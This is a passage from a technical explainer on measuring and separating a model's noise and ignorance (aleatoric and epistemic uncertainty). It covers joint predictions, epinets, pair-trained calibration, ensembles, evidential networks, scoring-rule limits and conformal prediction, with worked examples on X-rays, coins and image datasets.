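In a simple version of their proof, a player guesses the labels that two people will give the drawing, and wins €10 if exactly one guess is right. Suppose everyone uses the same label, but the player doesn't know which. Guessing "rabbit" for one person and "duck" for the other always wins. A model that treats the labels as independent gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance of winning, so a player who relies on it has no reason to prefer any pair. If they choose at random, they win only half the time.

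The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common or large. In the general version of the proof, the gap in reward between random guessing and the best decision shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. With ten people instead of two, random guessing earns 90% of the best possible reward.

The second theorem is a guarantee. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the expected reward from acting on a model's joint predictions falls short of the best achievable by at most:

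√(2 × excess joint log loss)

The excess is measured against the best joint prediction anyone could make from the same training data. An excess of 0.005 limits the shortfall to 0.1. In the game, the model that treats labels as independent has an excess of 0.693, which gives a limit of 1.18. This limit is larger than the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing about the shortfall.

This guarantee covers only decisions that depend on the combination of outcomes in the test, so good predictions for pairs don't guarantee good decisions about groups of ten. The guarantee also requires the joint loss to be only slightly above its floor, which the tester usually doesn't know.

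### A test on photographs

Osband and colleagues also propose producing joint predictions with an epinet, a small network attached to a larger one that has already been trained. The epinet takes the larger network's internal features and a list of random numbers as inputs, and its output adjusts the larger network's prediction. If the adjusted prediction for a photograph varies with the random numbers, that variation counts as ignorance, while any uncertainty in a prediction that stays the same counts as noise.

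For a joint prediction, the software draws one list of random numbers, multiplies the probabilities that the separate labels get with that list, and averages the products over many draws. In the rabbit example, half of the draws might give "rabbit" a 100% chance and the other half might give "duck" a 100% chance. The average is 50% for two rabbits, 50% for two ducks and 0% for one of each.

The researchers compared epinets with ensembles of up to 100 networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Adding an epinet to a network hardly changed its accuracy or its log loss on single photographs. But the network with an epinet had a much lower joint log loss than the 100-network ensemble, although it had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks combined. Models with similar errors on single outcomes can therefore differ greatly on joint ones, which supports the complaint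 that the ordinary score leaves something out.

However, the result depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. The labels of two random photographs, such as a dog and a bridge, are almost independent, so a joint score on a small random batch would hardly differ from the sum of the single scores. Very large batches would reveal more, but the work needed to test them grows exponentially with their size. The researchers instead filled each batch of ten with copies of just two photographs.

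Suppose a model labels ten photographs, each a copy of one of two originals, and gives an 80% chance to the correct label of each. Its log loss on a single label is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. If it treats all ten labels as independent, its joint loss is ten times that, or 2.23. If it treats copies of the same photograph as sharing a label, its joint loss is twice 0.223, or 0.446.

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design a model to exploit the repetition. They ran a second version in which they cropped and flipped each copy differently, and the epinet still did much better. But in both versions, every copy of a photograph had the same label. The test therefore gives a model a better score for predicting that copies will have matching labels, and it can't show whether the model would identify a picture that people label differently, like the rabbit-duck drawing.

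### Letting a model see one answer

Johnson and colleagues use pairs of answers to train a model as well as to test it. They collect two independent answers for every input, such as two doctors' opinions of each scan. They then train the model with ordinary log loss to predict the first answer from the input, and the second from both the input and the first answer. They compare showing the model the first answer to letting a student peek at someone else's, which improves the student's guess only if the student didn't already know the subject.

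After training, they calculate the probability of an answer y twice, once as the first answer and once as the second answer when the first was also y. The variance of the true probability, which measures the model's ignorance, is:

variance = p(y) × [p(y given y) − p(y)]

This equation rearranges Savage's formula for two heads in a row. The right-hand side expands to the chance that both answers are y minus the square of the chance that a single answer is y. This difference equals the variance of y's true probability among cases the model cannot distinguish.

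For three groups of X-ray scans, all with a forecast of 50%, the formula gives:

| Scans | Chance of a second "cast" after a first | Variance (ignorance) | Noise floor (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half with a 90% chance of "cast", half with 10% | 82% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Clear-cut | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.25 in every row, the Brier score that single opinions would give. The variance is the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues could find only a lower limit for it when each case had one label.

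Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if, among cases the model treats alike, its stated probability equals the average true probability and its stated variance equals the variance of the true probabilities. Their main theorem is that a model calibrated on pairs is second-order calibrated, and that every second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one model calibrated on pairs.

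This is useful because we can count pairs even though we can't observe true probabilities. In the middle row of the table, the model should predict a 41% chance that both doctors will recommend a cast (50% × 82%). If both do so for 41% of such scans, and the other combinations also occur as often as predicted, the variance of 0.16 is right.

A calibrated variance also gives intervals for the true probability. For at least 95% of cases with variance V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the forecast. If V is 0.0005, that distance is 10 percentage points. For the clear-cut scans, where V is 0.25, the interval runs from 0 to 1, as it should for a model that can't read them. Barber's proof that such intervals must usually be wide doesn't apply here, because it assumes each input occurs only once.

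### Removing the noise from an ordinary model's error

Two labels are useful even for a model that nobody trained on pairs. Suppose the model gives a probability q, the true probability is p, and the labels y₁ and y₂ are each 0 or 1. The expected values are:

squared error on one label: (y₁ − q)² averages p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

product of the errors on two labels: (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) averages (p − q)²

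The first includes the noise, while the second is the excess loss alone. The noise averages out of the product because chance affects the two labels independently. When a model gives every scan 50%, the product is +0.25 if the doctors agree and −0.25 if they disagree. The product averages zero over the ambiguous scans and 0.25 over the clear-cut ones.

Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct a model's intervals. They measure the products on a separate set of cases that each have two labels, compare them with the model's variance estimates, and adjust the intervals accordingly. The corrected intervals come with a guarantee that holds for any data-generating process, even if the model is badly calibrated.

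We can also estimate the average noise from how often two independent labels for the same case disagree. If both have the same true probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the Brier noise floor. If doctors disagree about 18% of scans, the noise floor is 0.09. With 400 independent pairs, this estimate has a standard error of at most 0.0125. A second independent label therefore lets us divide the model's average error into noise and ignorance without assumptions about the model. Training on pairs also gives an estimate for each kind of case.

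### Ambiguous pictures and the digits of pi

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with around 50 human labels each. The models predicted what fraction of people would choose each label. Pair-trained models learned from two randomly chosen labels at a time, while the other methods received the same labels as separate examples. The researchers compared each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error, both summed over all the classes.

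They also made a harder version. They added noise by splitting every class into three and choosing among the three at random, and added ignorance by scrambling the middle of each picture.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
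| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, network designed to notice unusual inputs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 although its actual error nearly tripled. The better of the two pair-trained networks gave an almost exactly correct estimate both times, and it matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy on the original pictures.

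The epinet did well on ImageNet, but it underestimated its error on the original pictures by a factor of almost five. Its designers trained it with the ordinary loss on single labels, and Johnson and colleagues point out that this produces good joint predictions only under certain assumptions about how the data arose.

In a second experiment, they trained a small language model from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Each training answer was a random true statement about the digit, such as that it is even or how it is spelled. Early digits came up more often than later ones, so the model learned the early ones better.

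A statement's probability is a poor guide to its truth here, because many different statements are true of any digit. So the researchers measured confidence as p(y), the probability of the statement, divided by p(y given y), its probability after it has already appeared once. The confidence is 1 if the first appearance doesn't make the second more likely.

| Digit | Statement | Probability at first | Probability after seeing it once | Confidence |
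|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236th, which the model had learned | "That's eight" | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2,506th, which it had not | "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506th | "That's the number six" | 1.0% | 3.3% | 0.29 |

A model with no information about the digit should have a confidence of 0.5 in "even", because half of the digits are even. Learning that the digit is even would therefore double the chance that another statement describes it as even.

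If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its statements that are false is at most one minus their average confidence. Releasing only statements with confidence above 0.95 would then keep that share below 5%. The researchers generated 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, and the share of false ones was usually slightly below this limit. Filtering by confidence also kept more statements, with fewer false ones among them, than filtering by probability or by how often the model repeated a claim.

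But the model was not perfectly calibrated. A false statement that the 236th digit "is spelled with 8 letters" received a confidence of about 15,000, when the maximum should be 1. The researchers recommend discarding any statement whose confidence is far above or below 1. The experiment used a small model and artificial questions, so it doesn't show that a large language model would be calibrated well enough for the limit to hold.

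They tried the same filter on a model that imitated experts crossing a frozen lake in a simulated grid. The experts always knew where the ice was unsafe, but the model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When it couldn't, the filter rejected every route across the lake and kept those that went around. An imitator without the filter would have crossed at random.

### What more labels add

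Two labels per case reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. For example, they can't distinguish between the following two groups of scans, which have the same mean and variance. In the first, half the scans have a 90% chance of a "cast" opinion and half have a 10% chance. In the second, 32% are certain to get a "cast" opinion, 32% are certain not to, and 36% have a 50% chance.

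| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one doctor says "cast" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two doctors both do | 41% | 41% |
| Chance that four doctors all do | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Noise floor, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Noise floor, log loss | 0.325 | 0.250 |

The hospital could not tell these groups apart with any number of two-label cases. This doesn't matter if it uses the Brier score, because the noise p(1 − p) depends only on p and p², whose averages can be estimated from pairs of labels. The noise floor for log loss also depends on the rest of the distribution of p, so it differs between the groups.

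Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to any number of labels, k. They call a model higher-order calibrated if it predicts the whole distribution of true probabilities correctly for each group of cases it treats alike. Such a model's estimates of noise and ignorance are both exactly right on average over the group, for every proper scoring rule.

Nobody can check this directly, but a tester can check whether a model correctly predicts the distribution of k labels. The researchers prove that a model that passes this test is close to higher-order calibrated, with an error proportional to 1/√k. With two possible outcomes, the predicted probabilities would have to move by an average of at most 50/√k percentage points to match the true ones. That limit is about 35 points for two labels and 5 for a hundred.

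The limit for two labels is loose, but k labels per case also give the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. The first two averages are enough for the Brier score. For log loss, each halving of the error in the noise estimate requires about 2.6 times as many labels per case.

The researchers also give a method that doesn't require retraining. They take an ordinary model, group the cases that receive similar forecasts, and collect k labels for a sample of cases in each group. They then replace the group's single forecast with the collection of label frequencies they found. On CIFAR-10H, the average error in the estimated noise, measured by entropy, was:

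| Method | Error in estimated noise |
|---|---|
| One label per picture | 0.501 |
| Two labels | 0.307 |
| Five labels | 0.158 |
| Ten labels | 0.088 |
| Fifty labels | 0.026 |
| Ensemble | 0.308 |
| Epinet | 0.307 |

Two labels did no better here than an ensemble or an epinet, although Johnson and colleagues found that pairs had a clear advantage on the same pictures. They scored variance, which pairs of labels can identify, whereas this study scored entropy, which requires more labels. The result for fifty labels looks better than it should, because the researchers defined the "true" probabilities from the same pool of roughly fifty labels.

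The estimates seem to pick out the right pictures. The pictures with the most ignorance relative to noise mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-up, and people identified them easily. Those with the most noise were mostly blurred or unclear, and people disagreed about them. A team could use the first group to decide what its model still has to learn.

On 36,000 faces labelled by emotion, this method reduced the error from 0.615 with one label to 0.139 with four. Training a model directly on sets of four labels reduced it only to 0.355, perhaps because the number of combinations to learn grows quickly with each added label.

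*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how many two-label cases it takes to measure whether such a model's stated variances are right. For a slightly perturbed version of the model, the measurement error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker test that needs only one label per case. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to two sets of cases, with a narrow range of possible true probabilities for one set and a wide range for the other. The outcome should occur 70% of the time in each set. If it occurs in 80% of one and 60% of the other, an ordinary calibration test that pools them would miss the fault. But the new test doesn't check the width of the range, so a model that gave every clear-cut X-ray 50%, with no range,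 would pass.

### When the second label is missing or misleading

The second label has to be independent of the first. Suppose the scans are ambiguous, but half the time the second doctor copies the first one's opinion. The doctors will then agree 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the variance formula gives 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.125. The hospital would wrongly conclude that its model was missing something.

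The choice of what to repeat also decides what counts as noise. A coin's hidden weight counts as something a model could learn if we toss the same coin twice, but as noise if we draw a new coin for the second toss. With the X-rays, a second opinion measures variation among doctors, so their disagreement counts as noise even if it comes from poor training. If all the doctors make the same mistake, a model that copies it will appear to have no ignorance. The same would be true of a model that copies a larger model's mistakes, however many labels the larger model supplies.

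Even with perfect labels, the guarantees hold only on average over cases that the model treats alike. If half the scans are ambiguous and half are clear-cut, and the model can't tell them apart and gives them all 50%, the correct variance for the group is 0.125, which is too high for every ambiguous scan and too low for every clear-cut one. A model that put all its cases into one group could be perfectly second-order calibrated and still give no help with any particular patient.

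The average also covers only the kinds of cases the pairs came from. In one of their artificial tests, Johnson and colleagues found their model was overconfident outside the range of its training data. They suggest combining pair training with a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Some of these methods model the inputs and outcomes together.

The most serious limit is that many events happen only once. Each patient has one health outcome, and each election has one result. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limit inherent in the task.

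Joint predictions about different events, which Osband and colleagues allow, are only a partial substitute. A forecaster who knows that the polls may be wrong everywhere should expect errors in several Senate races to go the same way, and a joint score would reward that. But chance can also link different events. Rain often falls on two neighbouring towns together because one storm crosses both, and even a meteorologist who knew every true probability would expect the two outcomes to be correlated.

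## Do a model's own estimates of its ignorance do better?

A hospital with only one outcome per patient can't use pairs of labels to separate noise from ignorance, but it could use a model that estimates its own ignorance. Instead of a single probability, some models return a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over what the true probability might be. The spread of that distribution is the model's estimate of its own ignorance. The hospital can compute it without a second label and without waiting for errors to accumulate.

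### Where the estimates come from

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution over its possible parameter settings, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the settings that fit the data. Each setting gives its own probability for a new case, and the spread of those probabilities is the model's estimate of its ignorance. The newcomer in the coin example did this with a single parameter. A neural network can have billions, so researchers use approximations. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, they run a trained network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measure how much the output varies.

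An ensemble uses a handful of separately trained networks in place of a distribution over settings and estimates ignorance by how much their forecasts disagree.

An evidential network is a single network that outputs the second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no question, it can return the two parameters of a Beta distribution. It might return Beta(1,1), the newcomer's opinion, for a scan unlike any in its training data, and Beta(500,500), the veteran's opinion, for a scan it has learned to recognise as ambiguous.

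Researchers usually split any of these second-order predictions with the same formula, given here for an ensemble:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

This is the BALD formula from the coin examples, rearranged. The disagreement, which is BALD, estimates ignorance, and the average entropy estimates noise. Suppose one member gives a scan a 90% chance of leading to a cast and another gives it 10%. Their averaged forecast is 50%, so the total entropy is 0.693. Each member's forecast has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves a disagreement of 0.368.

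| Members' forecasts | Total entropy | Average entropy (noise) | Disagreement (ignorance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the top row to several doctors who each say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the bottom row to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. The averaged forecast is 50% in every row, so its log loss is the same in every row, whatever the outcome. The split therefore contains information that the error doesn't.

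For numerical forecasts, researchers split the variance instead. If two members forecast 18° and 22°, each with a stated variance of 1, the total variance is 5, of which 1 counts as noise and 4 as ignorance.

The arithmetic is exact, but it describes the members' forecasts, which may be wrong. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that with two outcomes, total uncertainty can't exceed 0.693, so a case with the maximum estimated noise must have an estimated ignorance of zero. If every member forecasts 50% for a scan it can't classify, the formula counts all of the uncertainty as noise.

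### Confident and wrong

Johnson and colleagues' artificial test, in which an ensemble and a Gaussian process were confident while wrong, shows how this can happen. The input is a single number, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the outcome is yes or no. The true probability of "yes" swings up and down as x changes. By their formula, a full swing takes about 0.05 units of x near zero but about 0.7 units around x = 2. They drew 25,000 inputs with two outcomes each, which puts roughly 500 inputs in each of the fastest swings, so the models had plenty of data.

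Near zero, the true probability ranges from about 40% to 99%. A model that fit a smooth line through the middle would predict about 70% throughout and typically be wrong by about 20 percentage points.

The ensemble underestimated its ignorance of the fast swings because its eight networks all missed them in similar ways. The Gaussian process, a Bayesian model, made the same mistake because its prior's length scale, the distance over which probabilities can change substantially, was too long for the fast swings. An evidential network overestimated its ignorance around x = 2, where its probabilities were good. All of the models were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense, so a calibration test would not have revealed either kind of mistake.

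The Gaussian process failed partly because the researchers chose a long length scale to make the problem visible. They note that a shorter one fitted the data better and that a standard measure of fit could have identified it. But the ensemble and the Gaussian process were also overconfident near zero on a second, randomly generated curve, and with real data nobody could compare the forecasts with the true probabilities.

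The evidential network did badly on photographs too. On CIFAR-10H, the pictures with around 50 human labels each, its estimated squared error was 0.053 and its actual error was 0.430. This is partly because its formula limits how large its variance can be. The variance for each class is p(1 − p) divided by a number that grows with the evidence and, with ten classes, is always at least 11. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the variance for any class can't exceed 0.023, however wrong the network is.

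### Bias that passes for noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that such failures follow from how the methods work. Their first argument is about bias.

In the earlier temperature example, the noise had a variance of 4, the average forecast was 1° too high, and the disagreement among an ensemble's members did not include that shared bias. The bias can also inflate the estimate of noise. Many networks output a variance along with their central forecast, and they learn it from the size of their misses. If every member of an ensemble forecasts 21° when the true mean is 20°, their squared misses average 4 + 1² = 5, so each member will output a noise variance of 5. The ensemble's estimates are then 5 for noise and 0 for ignorance, when the correct values are 4 and 1, and its own forecasts contain no sign of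 the mistake.

The researchers show the effect on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and varies smoothly on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble had not learned the oscillations on the left, yet it estimated little ignorance and substantial noise there. They found the same problem with other methods and on a real dataset.

Their second argument is that ensembles also omit much of the variance. The members of a neural network ensemble usually learn from the same sample, so their disagreement doesn't show how forecasts would vary from one sample to another. If that sample leads every member to forecast 21.7° in the temperature example, their disagreement is zero, even though a different sample could have led them to forecast 20.3°.

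To measure how much was missing, the researchers drew 20 artificial datasets and trained ten networks on each, starting from different random numbers. The variation among all 200 networks reflects both the sample and the random start, but an ordinary ten-member ensemble captured only the effect of the random start. The other methods they tried, including ensembles whose members learned from resampled versions of one dataset, also gave estimates that were systematically too low.

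They recommend treating a model's estimate of its ignorance as a lower bound. This is sensible for ensembles, but some methods can also overestimate ignorance, as Johnson and colleagues' evidential network does around x = 2.

### Do the two estimates measure different things?

If a model's noise estimate absorbs some of its ignorance, its estimates of noise and ignorance may rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) checked for this in a comparison of nineteen methods, twelve of which produce second-order predictions that the entropy formula can split. For each of the twelve, it ranked the photographs in ImageNet by estimated noise and again by estimated ignorance. The rank correlations between the two orders were between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller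 photographs, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

We should expect some correlation, because ambiguous pictures are also relatively rare in ImageNet, so models have had less chance to learn about them. The researchers estimate that this rarity would produce a correlation of at most 0.45.

They had more success combining two separate methods, using the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions to estimate noise and the distance between a picture's internal features and those of the training pictures to estimate ignorance. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.15. The distance measure was also the best method for spotting corrupted pictures, but they had tuned it on pictures with the same severity of corruption, and it lost its advantage when they made the corruption worse.

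An earlier comparison, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022), also found that the two estimates interact, though less in ensembles than in other methods.

de Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation doesn't prove failure. If the ambiguous pictures in a dataset really are the ones that a model knows least about, then accurate estimates of noise and ignorance will be correlated. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they change one source of uncertainty at a time instead. Training on less data should raise the ignorance estimate and leave the noise estimate alone. Randomly swapping labels should do the reverse.

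For each change, they calculated the correlation between each estimate and the model's error rate. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the sizes of the correlations were:

| What the researchers changed | Ignorance estimate | Noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
| Share of labels swapped | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |

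The ignorance estimate behaved almost perfectly, but the noise estimate also varied with the amount of data. This result is better than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least for estimating ignorance alone. On four smaller datasets, though, no method consistently separated ignorance from noise.

Pretraining made the results worse. When the researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies of it on CIFAR-10, the ignorance estimates were very small, and both correlations that should have been zero were above 0.9. This may be because the copies shared a starting point. Mucsányi and colleagues used a pretrained network for their ImageNet tests, which might explain part of their result. Developers now build many systems on pretrained models, so the less favourable result may be the more relevant one.

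These tests also don't measure whether the estimates are the right size. An ensemble whose disagreement was always a quarter of its true squared error would have a perfect correlation and still be badly overconfident. The ensemble that Johnson and colleagues tested was overconfident by about that much on CIFAR-10H. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe whole datasets and may not hold for individual pictures.

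### Why no score rewards honesty about ignorance

Proper scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities. Several research groups have tried to do the same for second-order predictions by designing losses for evidential networks. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) found that these losses don't reward a network for reporting its ignorance accurately.

One common design scores every probability in the second-order distribution separately and takes the average. Let θ be the unknown chance of heads and y the outcome, where 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails. With the Brier score, the average loss is:

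average of (θ − y)² = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

The variance of θ represents the forecaster's ignorance, and here it counts as a penalty. The loss on one toss, whether it lands heads or tails, is:

| Reported distribution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), the newcomer's honest opinion | 0.333 |
| Beta(500,500), the veteran's honest opinion | 0.250 |
| Certainty that the chance of heads is 50% | 0.250 |

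The veteran's loss is about 0.0002 higher than that of someone who claims certainty. The newcomer can reduce the loss by a quarter by pretending to know that the coin is fair. A network trained this way will learn to output the same false certainty, however little data it has.

To counteract this, designers add a second penalty for moving away from a prior, which is usually the distribution that treats every probability as equally plausible. The result then depends on how much weight they give this penalty. Suppose a network has seen 100 tosses, half of them heads, and minimises its total log loss, averaged over θ as above, plus a weight times the penalty. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) The best report is:

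| Weight on the penalty | Reported distribution | Standard deviation of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(501,501) | 1.6 percentage points |
| 1 | Beta(51,51) | 4.9 percentage points |
| 10 | Beta(6,6) | 13.9 percentage points |

A weight of 1 gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. A weight of 0.1 counts each toss as ten tosses, and a weight of 10 counts it as a tenth of a toss. All three reports give heads a probability of 50%, so we can't tell from the error on the next toss which weight was right. Johnson and colleagues found that the size of their evidential network's estimates depended heavily on this setting, and that at every value they tried, the network failed to detect where it was fitting badly.

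In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether some other loss could solve the problem and concluded that there "seems to be no loss function" that does for second-order predictions what proper scoring rules do for probabilities. They worded this cautiously because their theorems apply only to losses that meet certain conditions.

The coin example shows why the problem is so general. Suppose someone reports a distribution R, and a loss assigns one penalty to R if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. If m is the mean of the person's actual beliefs about θ, they expect a loss of:

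m × (penalty for R if heads) + (1 − m) × (penalty for R if tails)

The spread of their beliefs doesn't appear in this expression. The newcomer and the veteran both have a mean of 1/2, so they expect the same loss from any report. If Beta(1,1) is the best report for the newcomer, it is also the best for the veteran, even though it misstates the veteran's beliefs. A loss that scores only the mean of the report, as the ordinary Brier score does, doesn't penalize honesty, but it gives neither of them a reason to report the spread honestly.

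The same obstacle prevented any list of errors from separating the ambiguous X-rays from the clear-cut ones. Bengs and colleagues trace it to a missing ground truth. Coin tosses can show whether a stated probability of heads is right, because the coin has a true chance of heads. But that chance is a single fixed number, so there is no true distribution over it to compare with the model's reported distribution.

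### What calibration leaves out

Jessica Hullman's *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog, examines why it is unsatisfying to stop asking models how ignorant they are, even if no score rewards an honest answer. Two calibrated forecasts of 50% can reflect very different amounts of knowledge. But someone who bases a decision only on a calibrated forecast can't do better than to treat its probabilities as the true ones, so in that restricted sense calibration removes the need to think about ignorance.

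Hullman notes that the same thing happens with ordinary probabilities. If a weather model is penalised only for naming the wrong outcome, it will learn to predict "rain" whether the chance is 55% or 95%, because that loss doesn't reward distinguishing them. Most people would think the difference matters, which suggests that the loss leaves out something they need. The same could be true of a loss that ignores the difference between the newcomer and the veteran.

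She finds it hard to say what incentive a forecaster who aims to minimise loss could have to report ignorance. She suggests that reporting it has less direct value, for example in communicating beliefs and finding out what went wrong with a model. The earlier coin game suggests a more direct value. Watching a toss before betting was worth far more to the newcomer than to the veteran, so a false report of certainty would cost the newcomer money. This incentive comes from the decision to gather more evidence, which a score on a single forecast doesn't cover.

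Bayesians can reply that they don't need a loss that rewards honest reporting, because their second-order distribution follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Bengs and colleagues largely agree, and conclude that learning at this level must be Bayesian. However, that distribution then depends on the prior. The Gaussian process that was confident and wrong near zero was also Bayesian, and its prior ruled out the kind of curve that generated the data.

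One of the researchers who developed higher-order calibration gives another reply in the comments on Hullman's post. The impossibility result applies to losses computed from one outcome per case. With two independent outcomes for the same case, a joint score gives both the newcomer and the veteran a reason to report the spread honestly. The theorem doesn't apply to this score, but the score requires repeated labels, which the hospital didn't have.

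### Checking the estimates against errors

Heiss and colleagues use errors to improve an ensemble's estimates even when each case has only one label. They adjust how extreme every member's forecast is and how far apart the members' forecasts are. They choose the combination of these two settings that gives the averaged forecast the lowest log loss on cases the ensemble didn't train on.

Suppose two members forecast 90% and 50%, which average 70%. The method works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Doubling the distance between the forecasts on that scale moves them to 96.4% and 25%, and their average falls to 60.7%. If such events happen about 60% of the time, the log loss improves, which suggests the members' forecasts were too close together. On text classification tasks, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing ways of calibrating ensembles. Some ensembles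 of five models outperformed conventionally calibrated ensembles of up to 50.

This helps only where moving the members changes their average. If two members predict 90% and 10%, doubling the distance between them in log-odds moves them to 98.8% and 1.2%. The estimated ignorance rises from 0.368 to 0.627, but the average is still 50%, so the log loss doesn't change. In such cases, the method relies on the assumption that settings that worked elsewhere also apply.

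The hospital could test the split more directly. Suppose its ensemble gives each of 1,000 scans an average forecast of 50%, and the members disagree strongly about half of the scans and hardly at all about the rest. A radiologist could read 50 scans from each half without seeing the patients' notes, and the hospital could compare her answers with the outcomes. If she gets 48 right where the members disagreed and 26 right where they agreed, disagreement identifies the scans on which the ensemble lacks knowledge. If she also gets 47 right where they agreed, the members agreed on those scans only because they all lacked the same knowledge.

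As de Jong and colleagues observe, people often have information that a model doesn't. If the radiologist had read the notes, they might explain her success, rather than something in the scans that the ensemble had failed to learn.

At the earlier prices, the 100 readings would cost €10,000. If the split proved accurate, sending the radiologist the remaining 450 scans that divided the ensemble would save about €360 on each, or €162,000 in total. The hospital could not have identified those scans from the ensemble's errors, because the log loss is 0.693 on all 1,000. It could use the ensemble's disagreement to choose which scans to send, but it needed the radiologist's record on both halves to know whether to trust that choice.

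## What can a good record of past errors hide?

The radiologist in the last example read 48 of 50 scans correctly, which suggests an accuracy of 96%. But with only 50 scans, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. Every measured error has a similar margin of uncertainty, whether or not anyone can divide the error into noise and ignorance. A measured error is also an average for one model over one set of cases, so someone deciding how far to trust a prediction may need to know more.

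### How precise is the measurement?

Suppose diagnostic software mislabels 50 of 1,000 new scans, an error rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

A perfect record also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. Software that has made no errors in 1,000 cases could therefore still fail on three patients in every thousand. When there are no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error.

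These ranges assume that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 scans came from 100 patients, and the software got all ten of a patient's scans right or all ten wrong, the test would give only as much information as 100 independent cases. The range would then run from 0.7% to 9.3%.

A model chosen for its low error rate also tends to look more accurate than it is. Suppose a hospital tests 20 programs, each on its own 1,000 scans, and all of them have a true error rate of 5%. The lowest measured error rate will typically be about 3.7%, by luck alone.

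A defender of predictive error can answer that statisticians know how to measure and reduce these margins. Testing the winning program again on fresh scans removes the effect of lucky selection, and using four times as many independent cases halves the range of uncertainty. Such testing becomes impractical mainly when errors are very rare and very harmful.

### From the average to one patient

An overall error rate of 5% could mean 1% for most patients and 81% for one in twenty, since 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 81% = 5%. If the hospital knows what the high-error patients have in common, it can measure their error rate separately. A test of 1,000 cases would include about 50 of them, with about 40 errors, which would be hard to miss. If it doesn't know, it sees only about 50 errors across all 1,000 cases, with no obvious pattern.

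Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the simplest version. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. She trains a model on some past patients and sets 99 others aside. For each of the 99, she computes the gap between the predicted and the actual fall. She then takes the 90th smallest gap, say 6 units. If the model predicts a fall of 12 for the next patient, the 90% interval is 6 to 18.

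The method works because the new patient's gap would be the hundredth. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the one the doctor chose. This holds for any model, although a terrible model will have very wide intervals. It is a strong result for anyone who bases confidence on past errors.

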